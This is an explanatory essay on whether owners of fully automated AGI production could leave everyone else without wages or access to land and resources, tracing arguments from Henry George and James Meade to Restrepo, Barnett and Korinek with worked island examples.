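# When one group owns automated production and others are cut off from resources

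## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

In one possible future, machines do all the work, a small group owns the machines, and everyone else has lost both their wages and the land, energy and materials they might have used to support themselves. *The benevolence of the butcher* (dr_s, 2023), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic, describes a modern version of this scenario. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through robots. About 10,000 people hold a share in this technology, and nobody else can use it because the group controls the computers it runs on and keeps the software closed. dr_s argued that these people could live very well by trading the products of their automated workers with each other, and could "leave everyone else to fend for themselves".

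The title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. dr_s argues that self-interest is also how industrial capitalism enriched so many people. Factories multiplied what workers could produce but still needed the workers, so owners had to pay them, gained from their education, and sold goods to them. An owner whose machines replace workers entirely has none of these reasons to care whether other people prosper, so those people would have to depend on the owner's kindness.

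### Three conditions

The scenario combines three separate conditions. The first is full automation, which means that production needs no human labour. The second is concentrated ownership, which means that one group, the owners, controls the automated production, while everyone else, the outsiders, holds no share of it. The third is loss of access, which means that outsiders cannot get enough land, water, energy and materials to produce for themselves. They might lose access through exclusion, when owners use law or force to keep them off the resources, or through pricing out, when owners bid more than outsiders can pay.

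Without full automation, outsiders keep some bargaining power. dr_s considered a world in which AI does all the thinking but nobody builds capable robots. In that world, farms, mines and steelworks still need human workers, so the owners of the AI must hire those workers or buy from them, and a strike would hurt the owners. The work might still be hard and poorly paid, and dr_s found it ironic that automation could send people back to the fields.

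If machines did all the work in a country of a million citizens, and each citizen owned a millionth of the machines, nobody would earn a wage and everybody would live on dividends. This arrangement would fail if the citizens didn't also control the machines. As dr_s pointed out, shares are only documents, and if a handful of people can give the AGI its orders, those people hold the power regardless of who owns the shares. Ownership in this scenario therefore has to mean control of the machines as well as legal title to them.

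Loss of access to resources is the condition that readers most easily overlook, and dr_s's original post did not spell it out. If the people of a farming valley keep their fields, wells, seed and tools, they can still grow food and trade with each other, even if AGI elsewhere means that no company will ever hire them. They may be poor, but they would not starve because of AGI. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted in the comments that the owners would presumably also have to take or own all the natural resources, and dr_s replied by describing outsiders pushed into enclaves and "starved of resources".

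These conditions also distinguish the scenario from some better-known worries. In mass unemployment, people who lose their jobs may still have land, a pension or shares. Extreme inequality may be objectionable, but it doesn't cut anyone off from the means of life if every outsider has a secure income that covers food, housing and medicine. The scenario also differs from an AI takeover because the machines obey their owners, so the danger comes from the people giving the orders. When a commenter suggested that a sufficiently powerful AGI would overthrow its nominal owner, dr_s answered that the post assumes a system of roughly human ability, capable enough to work under human control but not to outwit humanity.

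### Labour, capital and rent

The older versions of the idea use a few terms from economics. Labour is human work. Capital means things such as looms, lorries, data centres and robots that people have made to produce other things. A fixed resource is an input, such as land, that investment cannot increase or can increase only slowly. The distinction matters because a rival can build another robot but not another river valley.

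Each of these inputs brings its owner a different kind of income. Workers receive wages, and owners of capital receive interest or profit. Economists use "rent" to mean any income from owning a fixed resource, so a mine owner collects rent, as does a farmer whose soil is better than the neighbours'. Subsistence is the lowest income on which a person can stay alive, and market wages can fall below it.

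### Henry George's limiting case

Economists were asking whether machines could harm workers long before AI. David Ricardo at first believed that machinery would benefit workers by making goods cheaper without reducing demand for their labour. He withdrew this view in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to his *Principles of Political Economy* in 1821, and wrote that replacing human labour with machines is "often very injurious" to labourers. Ricardo used "net income" to mean rent and profit, while "gross income" also included what workers live on. He explained that he had wrongly assumed that a society's gross income rises whenever its net income does, when a machine can increase net income while reducing gross income.

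The American journalist and reformer Henry George (1879) asked who gains when an invention lets people produce the same goods with less work, in the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth* of *Progress and Poverty*. His answer depended on land. He assumed that people always want more wealth, so they mostly use the labour they save to produce more, which takes more land. He described a man in his own city who used to boil his own beans but, now rich, kept a town house that filled a block, several country houses and a stud of racehorses. Supplying him took at least a thousand times as much land as when he was poor.

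George worked through a numerical example. He ranked plots of land by what a given amount of labour and capital would produce on them. The worst land in use yields 20, which just covers ordinary wages and interest and leaves no rent. The owner of a plot that yields 25 can charge a rent of 5. Then an invention cuts the labour and capital needed for any given output by a tenth. Land rated at 18 now covers ordinary wages and interest, so producers seeking more wealth and workers seeking jobs move onto it. Rent on all the land already in use rises by 2, and the owner of the 25 plot can charge 7. Wages and interest are no higher than before, and they make up a smaller share of a larger total.

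This result depends on the amount of land of each quality, as George acknowledged. If there is plenty of land rated 19, cultivation stops there, and landowners share the gain with workers and investors. If there is very little land between 20 and 18, cultivation has to move onto land worse than 18, and wages and interest fall outright.

He then imagined that invention went on until production needed no labour at all. Wages and interest would be nothing, and "rent would take everything". Anyone who owned no land would live "at the whim or by the mercy of the land owners", who might keep such people for amusement or support them as paupers. In an 1891 open letter to Pope Leo XIII, which the website Wealth and Want excerpts in *Labor-Saving Devices*, George argued that landowners can take everything labour produces except what is needed to keep alive the labourers they want. By that reasoning,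 once landowners want no labourers, they have no commercial reason to leave anyone even subsistence.

George wrote that labour-saving machinery "everywhere fails to benefit laborers", but real wages in the industrial countries rose many times over in the following century. His limiting case, in which producers need no labour, does not depend on that forecast. While producers still need some labour, workers may capture part of the gain from each new machine, as they did.

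George's claim that interest would vanish seems stranger, since a fully automated economy would be full of capital. He reasoned that landowners who could get everything they wanted from nature without labour would not need anyone else's capital either. A modern reader might explain it by saying that robots that build robots could become very cheap, while land and ore stay scarce.

George's version also differs from dr_s's in who can have the machines. George was describing inventions in general use, and he set aside patents and similar monopolies as a separate matter. In his limiting case, anybody may have the machines, and outsiders are destitute because other people own the land. George therefore reached the same outcome with concentrated ownership of land alone, whereas dr_s started with concentrated ownership of machines and needed concentrated ownership of land as well.

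### James Meade's question

Worry about automation returned in the early 1960s. *Who owns the robots rules the world*, an article from the labour economics series IZA World of Labor, recounts that many Americans feared automation was eliminating thousands of jobs a week, and that the Kennedy and Johnson administrations looked into the matter. Full employment returned and the fear passed. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, the British economist James Meade (1964) assumed that government policy would keep everyone in work, and worried instead about what the work would pay.

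Meade observed that a wage both guides employers in deciding how much labour to use and determines how well workers live. The best wage for the first purpose may be terrible for the second. Suppose that a hundred people work in a plant with an output of £1,000 an hour, and that one more worker would add only £1. Output per head, or the average product, is £10. But the wage that leads employers to use all the available labour is close to the extra £1, which economists call the marginal product. At that wage the workers receive about £100 between them and the owners keep £900. Meade thought that automation might well widen this gap by raising the average product faster than the marginal product.

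He had seen an extreme case in Mauritius, a sugar island where a few rich families owned most of the best land. The elimination of malaria in 1946–7 had cut the death rate from about 44 to 14 per thousand, and the population was growing by 3 per cent a year. Labour was becoming so plentiful that the efficient wage was very low. If the wage had fallen to zero, nearly all the island's income would have gone to a few "sugar barons".

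Meade then put numbers on the British case, with a formula for the share of all personal income that a rich group receives:

*i = p(1 − q) + lq*

Here *q* is the fraction of income earned by working, so 1 − *q* is the capital share, the part that goes to owners of productive assets. The group's share of property income is *p*, and its share of earnings is *l*. For the richest 5 per cent of Britons in 1959, Meade estimated *p* at 66 per cent and *l* at 17 per cent. With *q* at 85 per cent, roughly its level at the time, the group received 24 per cent of all income. If automation lowered *q* to 75 per cent and nothing else changed, the group would receive 29 per cent.

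Full automation means setting *q* to zero, so the earnings term disappears and the distribution of income becomes the distribution of property income. By Meade's figures, 5 per cent of the population received 92 per cent of British property income in 1959. (This is higher than 66 per cent because it counts the people with the most property income, while the formula counts those with the most total income.) With the same pattern of ownership and no wages, the other 95 per cent would have lived on 8 per cent of national income. Property was unevenly spread among them, and many had none. If the 8 per cent were shared evenly, it might still provide a comfortable living in a rich enough country.

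In Meade's version, people without much property still earned wages. He imagined Britain as "a wealthy edition of Mauritius", with some enormously rich property owners, a small workforce in the automated industries, and everybody else in low-paid work as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He called it the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise and found it hideous. He complained that most people talked about automation as if the problem would be how to fill their leisure. He wanted to know what they would do when "practically the whole of the output goes to a few property owners". He considered four alternatives to this outcome, from stronger trade unions to state ownership.

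The footmen in Meade's picture can sell their labor because the rich want human service that no machine can supply. AGI with capable robots would remove most of that demand, though some owners might still prefer a human butler. Meade's paradise would then become George's limiting case, with factories and machines added to the land. In both men's accounts, this outcome follows from existing property titles and the resulting prices, without the owners having to seize anything new.

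### How close is full automation?

In late 2026 production still depends on human labour almost everywhere, but this is changing quickly, and faster in office work than in physical work. The broadest test of office work is the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects, from architecture to video, with what a paid professional delivered. In the best result reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, against a best of 2.5 per cent when the test appeared less than a year earlier. Anthropic has since released a newer version. Progress is further along in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,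 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, found that public models are rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. In its original results this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the new results show some abilities still growing exponentially. Newsroom America also reported that judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. About five million robots already work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but the scenario requires machines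 that can do whatever people do, in places nobody has prepared for them. Sellers (2026) reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled this year, but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. The robot maker Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

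## Why could those shut out not work and trade among themselves?

The strongest argument against the scenario is that people could still work even if robots can do every job. Outsiders everywhere could go on working for each other, like the people of the farming valley who kept their fields and tools. On this view, if the owners withdrew, they would at worst leave everyone else with the economy they already had.

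In the Adam Smith Institute's *But what if AI and the robots do take all our jobs?*, Tim Worstall argued that people cannot end up with neither work nor goods. Either ordinary people get to consume what the machines produce and are rich without working, or they don't and "still have jobs doing exactly what we do now", meeting each other's wants. He pointed to farming, where machines have replaced nearly all the workers, and people who own neither land nor tractors now get far more food at far lower prices. This example is weaker than the rest of his argument, because displaced farm workers found other employers, and there would be none under full automation.

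### From Simon to Restrepo

Economists have had a more exact version of this argument since the 1960s. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, set it out in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, and Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) retraces his steps. Simon imagined an economy with a single good, which people can either consume or save and use as capital. Making one unit takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. If the wage is *w* and the interest rate is *r*, competition brings the cost of a unit into line with its price, which is 1:

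*wa + (1 + r)b = 1*

Suppose an invention halves the labour needed to make a unit. A unit now costs less than it sells for, so producers expand and compete for workers. If people save enough to keep the interest rate steady, the wage has to double before cost equals price again. An invention that saves capital also raises the wage. Workers collect the whole gain because labour is the only input in fixed supply, while saving can always provide more capital. In Henry George's example, land was in fixed supply, so landowners collected the gain.

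In *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), Caselli and Manning unknowingly extended Simon's result to an economy with many goods and many kinds of worker. They found that better technology raises the average wage as long as machines and other investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They assumed competitive markets, a steady interest rate and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. They noted that the result could fail if, for example, robots needed some rare earth, because the benefits of the new technology might then go to whoever owned the rare earth.

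Full automation is a difficult case for Simon's equation, because *a* becomes zero, the wage drops out, and the equation no longer determines what a worker earns. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, built a model for this case. For each kind of work, he wrote the amount that gets done as

*X = L + Q/α*

where *L* is the work that people do, *Q* is the compute (computing capacity) that AI systems use on it, and *α* is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. Restrepo defined AGI as the point at which *α* is finite for every kind of work, so that enough compute could replace anybody. He included physical work by treating *Q*, where necessary, as a bundle of compute and energy that also runs machines. He then assumed that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit, although at any given moment there is only so much of it.

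Because compute is scarce, a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses, and the value of that compute sets the wage. If replacing a nurse took 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce £1,000 worth of goods a year elsewhere, the nurse would earn £50,000 a year. Some work might still be done only by people because automating it isn't worth the compute. Restrepo suggested crafts and hospitality as possible examples, but the cost of automating such work would still limit its pay.

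As compute grows, the nurse's £50,000 becomes a smaller share of the economy. Restrepo cited estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even using the higher estimate for the brain, eight billion people's brains together perform fewer than 10²⁸. Workers' share of income therefore falls towards zero, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. But a tiny share of an enormous economy may still be a good living, and Restrepo states in Proposition 6 that total wages never fall below their level before AGI.

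### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo's proof rests on a thought experiment. Suppose a country's million workers produced £30 billion a year before AGI, or £30,000 each. In his pre-AGI economy, labour is the only scarce input, so workers receive all the output as wages. After AGI arrives, 10,000 of the workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, move to a "no-AGI zone" and work as they did before. With constant returns to scale, this 1 per cent of the old workforce produces 1 per cent of the old output, or £300 million a year.

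The AGI economy loses whatever these people were adding to its output. In a competitive market each worker's pay equals the amount that worker adds, so the loss equals the group's current wages. Suppose average pay in the AGI economy had fallen to £20,000. The group would be earning £200 million, so the move would reduce the AGI economy's output by £200 million but yield £300 million, raising the country's total output. But a competitive economy already uses its people and machines in the way that produces the most, so no such gain is possible. The average wage therefore can't be below £30,000.

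This proof works even if nobody sets up the zone. But if the owners refused all dealings with the outsiders, the outsiders would actually be living in it, and by the same arithmetic they would produce £30,000 each on average.

The proof needs competitive markets so that workers are paid what they add to output and no gains go unclaimed. It needs constant returns to scale so that a small group can reproduce the old economy on a smaller scale. It needs compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, the people in the zone might lack something that the AGI economy is using.

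Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) questioned all three assumptions in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo, and called the benefits to workers "much less assured". They warned that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AGI firms overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer be paid what they add to output. They also called it a strong assumption that output doubles when only labour and compute double, since materials such as rare earths might limit growth. They wrote that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour for Restrepo's results to hold.

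They also questioned the starting point. Restrepo compared full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already use computers and may earn more because of them. Wages could therefore fall below today's level even if they were guaranteed not to fall below those of an economy without computers. The self-sufficiency argument can still hold if the outsiders take today's computers, lorries and factories into the zone with them, but that would depend on who owns the equipment.

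### The total can rise while many people lose

Proposition 6 concerns total wages. If 50 plumbers and 50 translators each earn £30,000, their wages total £3 million. After AGI arrives, robots might remain bad at plumbing for a while, and plumbers' pay might rise to £60,000 while translators' pay falls to £5,000. Total wages would then be £3.25 million, which satisfies the proposition even though half the workers have lost five-sixths of their income.

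Restrepo showed that losses of this kind are likely when AI's abilities, rather than the supply of compute, set the pace of automation. People whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large premium for their scarce skills. As soon as AI can do the last of their tasks, the premium vanishes and their wage drops to the cost of the compute that would replace them. If compute is the limit, the change is more gradual, and workers have time to move to other tasks. Caselli and Manning likewise allowed that most workers might lose, and that there might be no demand for some of them even at a wage of zero. They thought a government could prevent this by taxing the workers who gained and paying those who lost. They also showed that every worker gains if people can move freely between occupations, because wages in all occupations then rise together.

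The translators cannot retreat to the zone either, because the proof requires a group with the full mix of skills. Plumbers who earn £60,000 outside have no reason to join for £30,000, so the translators would be left without plumbers. If the owners shunned everyone, the plumbers would have no better offer and could join the translators. The self-sufficiency argument is therefore strongest when owners have no use for any outsider, as long as the outsiders still have land and materials to work with.

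### Where the proof breaks down

Restrepo acknowledged that "the logic breaks down" if production also depends on other finite resources, because the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for them. The 10,000 people who move to the zone need fields, water and ore. If they take these from the AGI economy, its output falls by more than their wages, and the proof's central comparison no longer works. If they take none, they can't produce what they used to.

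He gave two reasons to think the damage would be limited. The first is that AGI would help expand the supply of things like land and energy, though this would help outsiders only if they could use or afford the new supply. The second, given in a footnote, is that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise. The proof is the same as before, except that the people who leave take 1 per cent of the land with them. The zone then produces 1 per cent of the old output, and the AGI economy loses these people's wages plus the rent on their land. Since the move can't increase total output, wages and rents together must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

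Suppose that in the country of a million workers, the old £30 billion consisted of £20 billion in wages and £10 billion in rent. After AGI, wages fall to £12 billion and rents rise to £25 billion, so the total rises to £37 billion, as the footnote requires. The income of a worker with an average job and an average piece of land rises from £30,000 to £37,000. A worker with the same job but no land drops from £20,000 to £12,000, and must now rent a home and buy food in a country where land costs two and a half times as much.

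Restrepo argues in a footnote that AGI cannot make people collectively worse off because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Everyone is born with their own labour, but many people own no land. This reasoning applies to a person who owns a typical share of every factor, but not to a tenant, or to a farmer whose land title the owners of automated production can ignore.

### A hundred people and a hundred acres

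An island has 100 people, and each of them holds one acre. The amount of food they can grow in a year depends on labour and land:

*output = √(labour × land)*

This formula has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both the people and the acres doubles the harvest. Doubling only the people raises it by about 41 per cent, because each person has less land to work. With 100 people on 100 acres, the harvest is 100 units, or 1 each. Each person needs 0.4 units to subsist.

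**Case A.** Ten of the islanders build robots that can do any kind of work. They withdraw to their own 10 acres with the robots and have no further contact with the others. The other 90 people still have 90 acres, so they grow √(90 × 90) = 90 units, or 1 each. The owners may become very rich, but nobody in the no-AGI zone they left behind is any poorer than before.

In **Case B**, the owners guard 91 acres, 81 of which belonged to their neighbours. The 90 outsiders now have 9 acres between them and grow √(90 × 9), or about 28.5 units. That comes to 0.32 each, which is below subsistence. Nine acres can keep at most 56 people alive, so at least 34 must die or leave the island.

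In **Case C**, the owners guard all 100 acres. The outsiders' harvest is √(90 × 0), which is zero. They may be healthy, skilled and willing to work, but they have no land to farm.

In all three cases, the robots are equally capable and the owners hire no one. The cases differ only in how much land the outsiders can use. Whether the owners farm the 81 acres or leave them unused makes no difference to the outsiders.

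The owners would have to take a great deal of land before anybody starved. If they took half of the outsiders' 90 acres, each outsider would still have 0.71 units. The outsiders can subsist on 14.4 acres, so the owners would have to guard more than 85 per cent of the island to push them below subsistence. This threshold depends on the formula, which lets people make up for lost land by working the rest more intensively. If each acre yielded 1 unit however much people worked it, the 90 outsiders would need 36 acres. The quality of the land also matters, since nine acres with the island's only spring are worth more than nine acres of rock.

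The theory of trade doesn't rule out cases B and C. Economists often argue that even a much weaker partner gains from trade by specialising in whatever it does least badly. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post about superintelligent AI, points out that this holds only under certain conditions, and that a stronger party that can take the other side's resources doesn't need to trade for them. People with an army of robots might be in that position, depending on their motives and the resistance they met. Owners might also get the land by outbidding the outsiders, though they would then have to pay whoever owned it.

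### What else a separate economy needs

People who can't find employers have tried to build economies of their own, and their attempts show what is hard to do without. In March 1932 an unemployed veteran in Compton, California, offered to harvest a vegetable grower's crop for a share of it. His neighbours joined him within days. Leab's *Barter and Self-Help Groups 1932-33* reports that the resulting association had more than 75,000 member families a year later. Two days' work a week entitled a family to a week's rations, when there was food to hand out. Taylor and Kerr's *Whither Self-Help?* (1934) reported that about half of the families in Los Angeles County were active. They received up to 50 or 75 per cent of a minimum food budget, much of it in carrots and oranges. The barbers and shoe repairers among them served the others.

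Members of these groups had plenty of labour and skill but very little land, so they ate what nearby farmers couldn't sell. San Francisco's groups lasted only a short time, partly because they were far from the farms, though political infighting and fairly adequate public relief also contributed. Leab found that all the groups soon needed cash for things they could neither make nor barter for, such as petrol, oil, electricity and water. One group was given hundreds of pairs of used shoes but had no money to repair them. Fuel was a constant problem, and in Los Angeles the county and local businesses donated petrol for the lorries. Leab concluded that the groups never fully supported themselves and that most of their members stayed on relief.

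Taylor and Kerr thought the groups produced little because they had no machinery, not because they relied on barter, and that a competent group might be able to sustain itself if it had equipment. They admired the Unemployed Exchange Association in Oakland, which refused donations and credited its members with 100 points for each hour of work. Many members were getting better dental care for their points than they had ever had. The association used government money, which it recorded as loans, for transport and a small sawmill. In 1934 the novelist Upton Sinclair ran unsuccessfully for governor of California on a plan that drew on this example. According to YES! Magazine's *5,000 Years of Empire*, he wanted to turn the state's idle farmland and factories into workers' cooperatives, which would have supplied the machinery the groups lacked.

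The Californian groups are an imperfect test of the self-sufficiency argument because their members were a minority in an economy that carried on without them. They had workers such as barbers and loggers, but they had no oil wells and used donated petrol. If 10,000 owners withdrew from the world and left everyone else the refineries, power stations and farms, the outsiders would have a complete economy, as in case A. If the owners kept those things, the outsiders would be in the same position as the unemployed in Los Angeles, except that they would get no donated petrol.

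Having more members would not by itself solve this problem. Argentina's barter clubs began in 1995 with about 30 people and spread rapidly as the economy collapsed. *The Rise and Fall of the Great Bartering Network* (Valente, 2002) puts their peak membership at nearly three million, while *Contestations and Contradictions in the Argentine Redes de Trueque* (Gómez and de Wit) puts it at 2.5 million. Members paid each other in credits that the clubs printed. One member, Cecilia Vázquez, told Valente that her cakes sold well until her credits would no longer buy any ingredients and she had to start spending her pesos. Large producers had begun to sell their goods outside the clubs. The credits also lost value. One of the founders said that nearly 90 per cent of those in circulation were forgeries, and some prices rose to 40 times their original level. By November 2002 the number of regular members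 had fallen to 250,000. A separate economy therefore also needs money that people trust, but even trusted credits could not have bought flour if nobody in the clubs was selling it.

A separate economy could also be too small to make some goods efficiently. Constant returns to scale implies that a village can produce as much per person as a continent, which is roughly true of growing beans but false of making vaccines or computer chips. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* notes that returns to labour and capital might be somewhat decreasing, because natural resources don't grow with them, or somewhat increasing, because a larger world has other advantages. Several billion outsiders who could trade freely would have all the scale they needed. If the owners confined them to scattered enclaves, as dr_s imagined, the outsiders would lose much of that scale even if each enclave had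 good soil.

Outsiders can rebuild tools, unlike land, but they need food while they do it. On the island, a person who grows 1 unit a year and needs 0.4 can save 0.6, so eight months of saving would feed that person through a year without a harvest. People who lost their wages and their access to shops at the same time, and had no stored food, might have the land and knowledge to support themselves and still die before the first crop came in.

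The outsiders' ability to go back to their old economy also shrinks the longer they depend on the owners' machines. Restrepo's proof moves the old workforce into the zone with its skills intact. This assumption is reasonable if the owners withdraw soon after automation, when the farmers, surgeons and power engineers are still in practice. After 30 years of machines doing everything, few people would ever have set a bone or run a power station, and much of the old equipment would be scrap.

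Finally, outsiders need the government's permission to trade among themselves. Gómez and de Wit note that governments frequently repress local currencies because these challenge the central bank's monopoly on issuing money. Argentina's government was unusually helpful. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Barter*, it exempted pure barter from a 21 per cent sales tax and pressed large companies to supply raw materials in exchange for credits. A government that answered to the owners could obstruct such trade without using soldiers. For instance, it could demand taxes in official money, which outsiders could get only by selling the owners something they wanted, and it could seize the land of anyone who failed to pay.

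## Could the market alone price people out of land, energy and food?

Outsiders could lose access to land, energy and food even if nobody took anything from them. The owners of robots might find more profitable uses for a field than growing food for the poor, and they could then outbid the poor for it. The ordinary courts and police who already stop people from farming other people's land would be enough to protect the owners' claim.

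In **Case D**, the 100 islanders hire workers and rent land from each other in a competitive market, and some of them own no land. The harvest is still √(labour × land). With 100 workers on 100 acres, one more worker would add about 0.5 units, so the wage is 0.5. One more acre would add about the same amount, so the rent per acre is also 0.5. A landless worker can live on this wage, since subsistence is 0.4. Then some of the islanders build 9,900 robots that each work exactly as well as a person.

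| | Before the robots | After the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, human and robot | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harvest | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Rent per acre | 0.5 | 5 |
| Income of a worker with no land | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Income of a worker with one acre | 1 | 5.05 |

The island now grows ten times as much food, yet a landless worker earns only an eighth of subsistence. Renting land to farm would earn them no more. At a rent of 5 units per acre, a landless person would do best to rent a hundredth of an acre, which yields 0.1 units, and would owe half of that to the landlord. The wage falls below the subsistence level of 0.4 units once there are 57 robots, far fewer than the 9,900 in this example.

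The island still has customers when its workers can no longer buy anything, because landowners and robot owners can spend their income on each other's products or on more robots. Landowners collect 500 units in rent, robot owners collect 495 for their robots' work, and the human workers get 5 between them.

Owning land protects islanders from being priced out. If every islander still had an acre, the robots would make all of them richer, including those who owned no robots. Even 0.07 acres would bring in enough rent to lift a worker to subsistence. Islanders who never had land are ruined, as are those who sold it too early. An islander who sold an acre for ten years' rent at the old rate received 5 units, and the buyer now collects 5 units in rent every year.

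### Barnett's forecast

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, made a similar argument about the economy as a whole. His article, which the research group Epoch AI published, uses a standard formula for output:

*Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ*

Here *L* is labour, including the work that AGI does, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or any other fixed resource. *A* measures the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The island's formula is a special case with no capital, in which *a* and *c* are both one half.

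Nobody can double the land, however. If AGI multiplies labour and capital by *n* while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of *n⁻ᶜ*, which is always less than 1. On the island, *n* was 100 and *c* was one half, so the wage fell to a tenth of its old level.

Barnett thought that a shortage of factories and infrastructure might also hold wages down for a time. Doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking, whereas the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. If AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they work with, each extra worker, human or not, adds little output.

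Better technology counteracts this by raising *A*, which raises the wage. Technology has outpaced population growth since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett found it plausible that AGI would speed up innovation enough to keep wages high for many years. He didn't think this could last. If productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must slow down at some point, and the scarcity of land and energy would then matter more.

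Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation limited how far wages could fall. When they dropped below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGI removes this limit because robots don't starve. A person needs about 100 watts of power from food. If an AI could do the same work on 10 watts, its owner could profit from running it at a wage too low to keep a person alive.

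Suppose running and replacing a robot on the island costs 0.01 units a year. At a wage of 0.05, every robot makes a profit, so the owners keep adding robots until the wage falls to 0.01, which happens at 250,000 workers. Now suppose an invention makes the whole island ten times as productive. The wage rises tenfold, but this makes robots more profitable, so the owners add more until the wage is back at 0.01. The invention raises the rent and the number of robots, but landless workers gain only while the owners are still adding robots. Technology can protect wages as long as it improves faster than the number of robots grows.

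Barnett guessed that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds are his own judgement rather than a result of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer human service. He said he was not predicting starvation, because people could live on investments, public benefits or charity. He was broadly optimistic about human welfare, but he didn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Outsiders have no such investments, so they would have to depend on benefits, charity or whatever land they held.

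### When wages rise and when they fall

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, described a "return of scarcity". Once machines can reproduce labour, growth continues until it is limited by something that nobody can reproduce, such as land. Real wages then fall, and the owners of the scarce input collect all the rents. This is close to Henry George's limiting case. They added that a government could tax these rents without discouraging production, since the supply of land doesn't shrink when its owners earn less.

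*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition to full automation. It divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. As automation moves up the ranking, the economy becomes more productive, which at first raises the wages of people doing the remaining tasks. If automation then outpaces investment, labour becomes too abundant and wages fall. When machines can do the last task, wages drop to the cost of replacing a worker with a machine, as in Restrepo's model. In simulations where this happens within 20 years or within 5, wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual.

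In these simulations, wages collapse from the high level they reach while a few tasks still need people, so they do not necessarily fall below subsistence. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource such as minerals to the model, growth eventually stalled and the outlook for wages got worse. In a separate extension, they let machines automate research, which raised the returns to every input, including wages. Barnett's forecast also depends on whether innovation outweighs scarcity.

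Wages could also fall without any shortage of land. Caselli and Manning's main result assumes a constant interest rate, but they showed that real wages may fall if technology raises it. Herbert Simon's equation shows why. Workers get only what remains of each unit's price after the cost of capital, (1 + *r*)*b*, where *r* is the interest rate. If the price is 1 and *b* is one half, 0.475 is left for wages at an interest rate of 5 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent and nothing at 100 per cent.

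Machines that build more machines could cause such a rise in interest rates. An investor who can earn 50 per cent a year from robots that work alone has no reason to finance a lorry for a human driver at 5 per cent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel (2025) expected interest rates to be many times higher than 5 per cent. Workers would respond by using fewer and simpler tools, so their wages would fall towards what they could produce with their bare hands. As with land, this would harm people who have to rent or borrow, while a driver who already owns a lorry would keep the high return on it.

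Weak competition could have a similar effect. Caselli and Manning noted that wages can fall if new technology lets companies raise their prices further above their costs. This matters if one group controls all the machines, because it would not have to pass its savings on to anyone.

### Does comparative advantage protect human workers?

The economics writer Noah Smith took a more hopeful view in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he republished in 2026 with a new introduction. He accepted that AI may become better than people at every task, but argued that people might still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than anyone else would. Even a worker who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

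In Smith's example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in a one-hour appointment, while an AI doctor using one gigaflop of compute would produce $1,000. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 if the AI worked as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. It makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though the AI would produce five times as much value there.

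Many readers told Smith he had underestimated how cheap compute would become. He replied that abundance doesn't weaken the argument, because a richer society also finds more valuable uses for its compute. People can do the jobs that aren't worth using compute on, as in Restrepo's model. He thought customers in a very rich society might pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment or $300 for a haircut.

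Barnett objected that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not a living wage. Anyone can find work by agreeing to do it for almost nothing. Trade makes both sides better off than they would be without it, but a landless worker in case D who goes from nothing to 0.05 units still starves.

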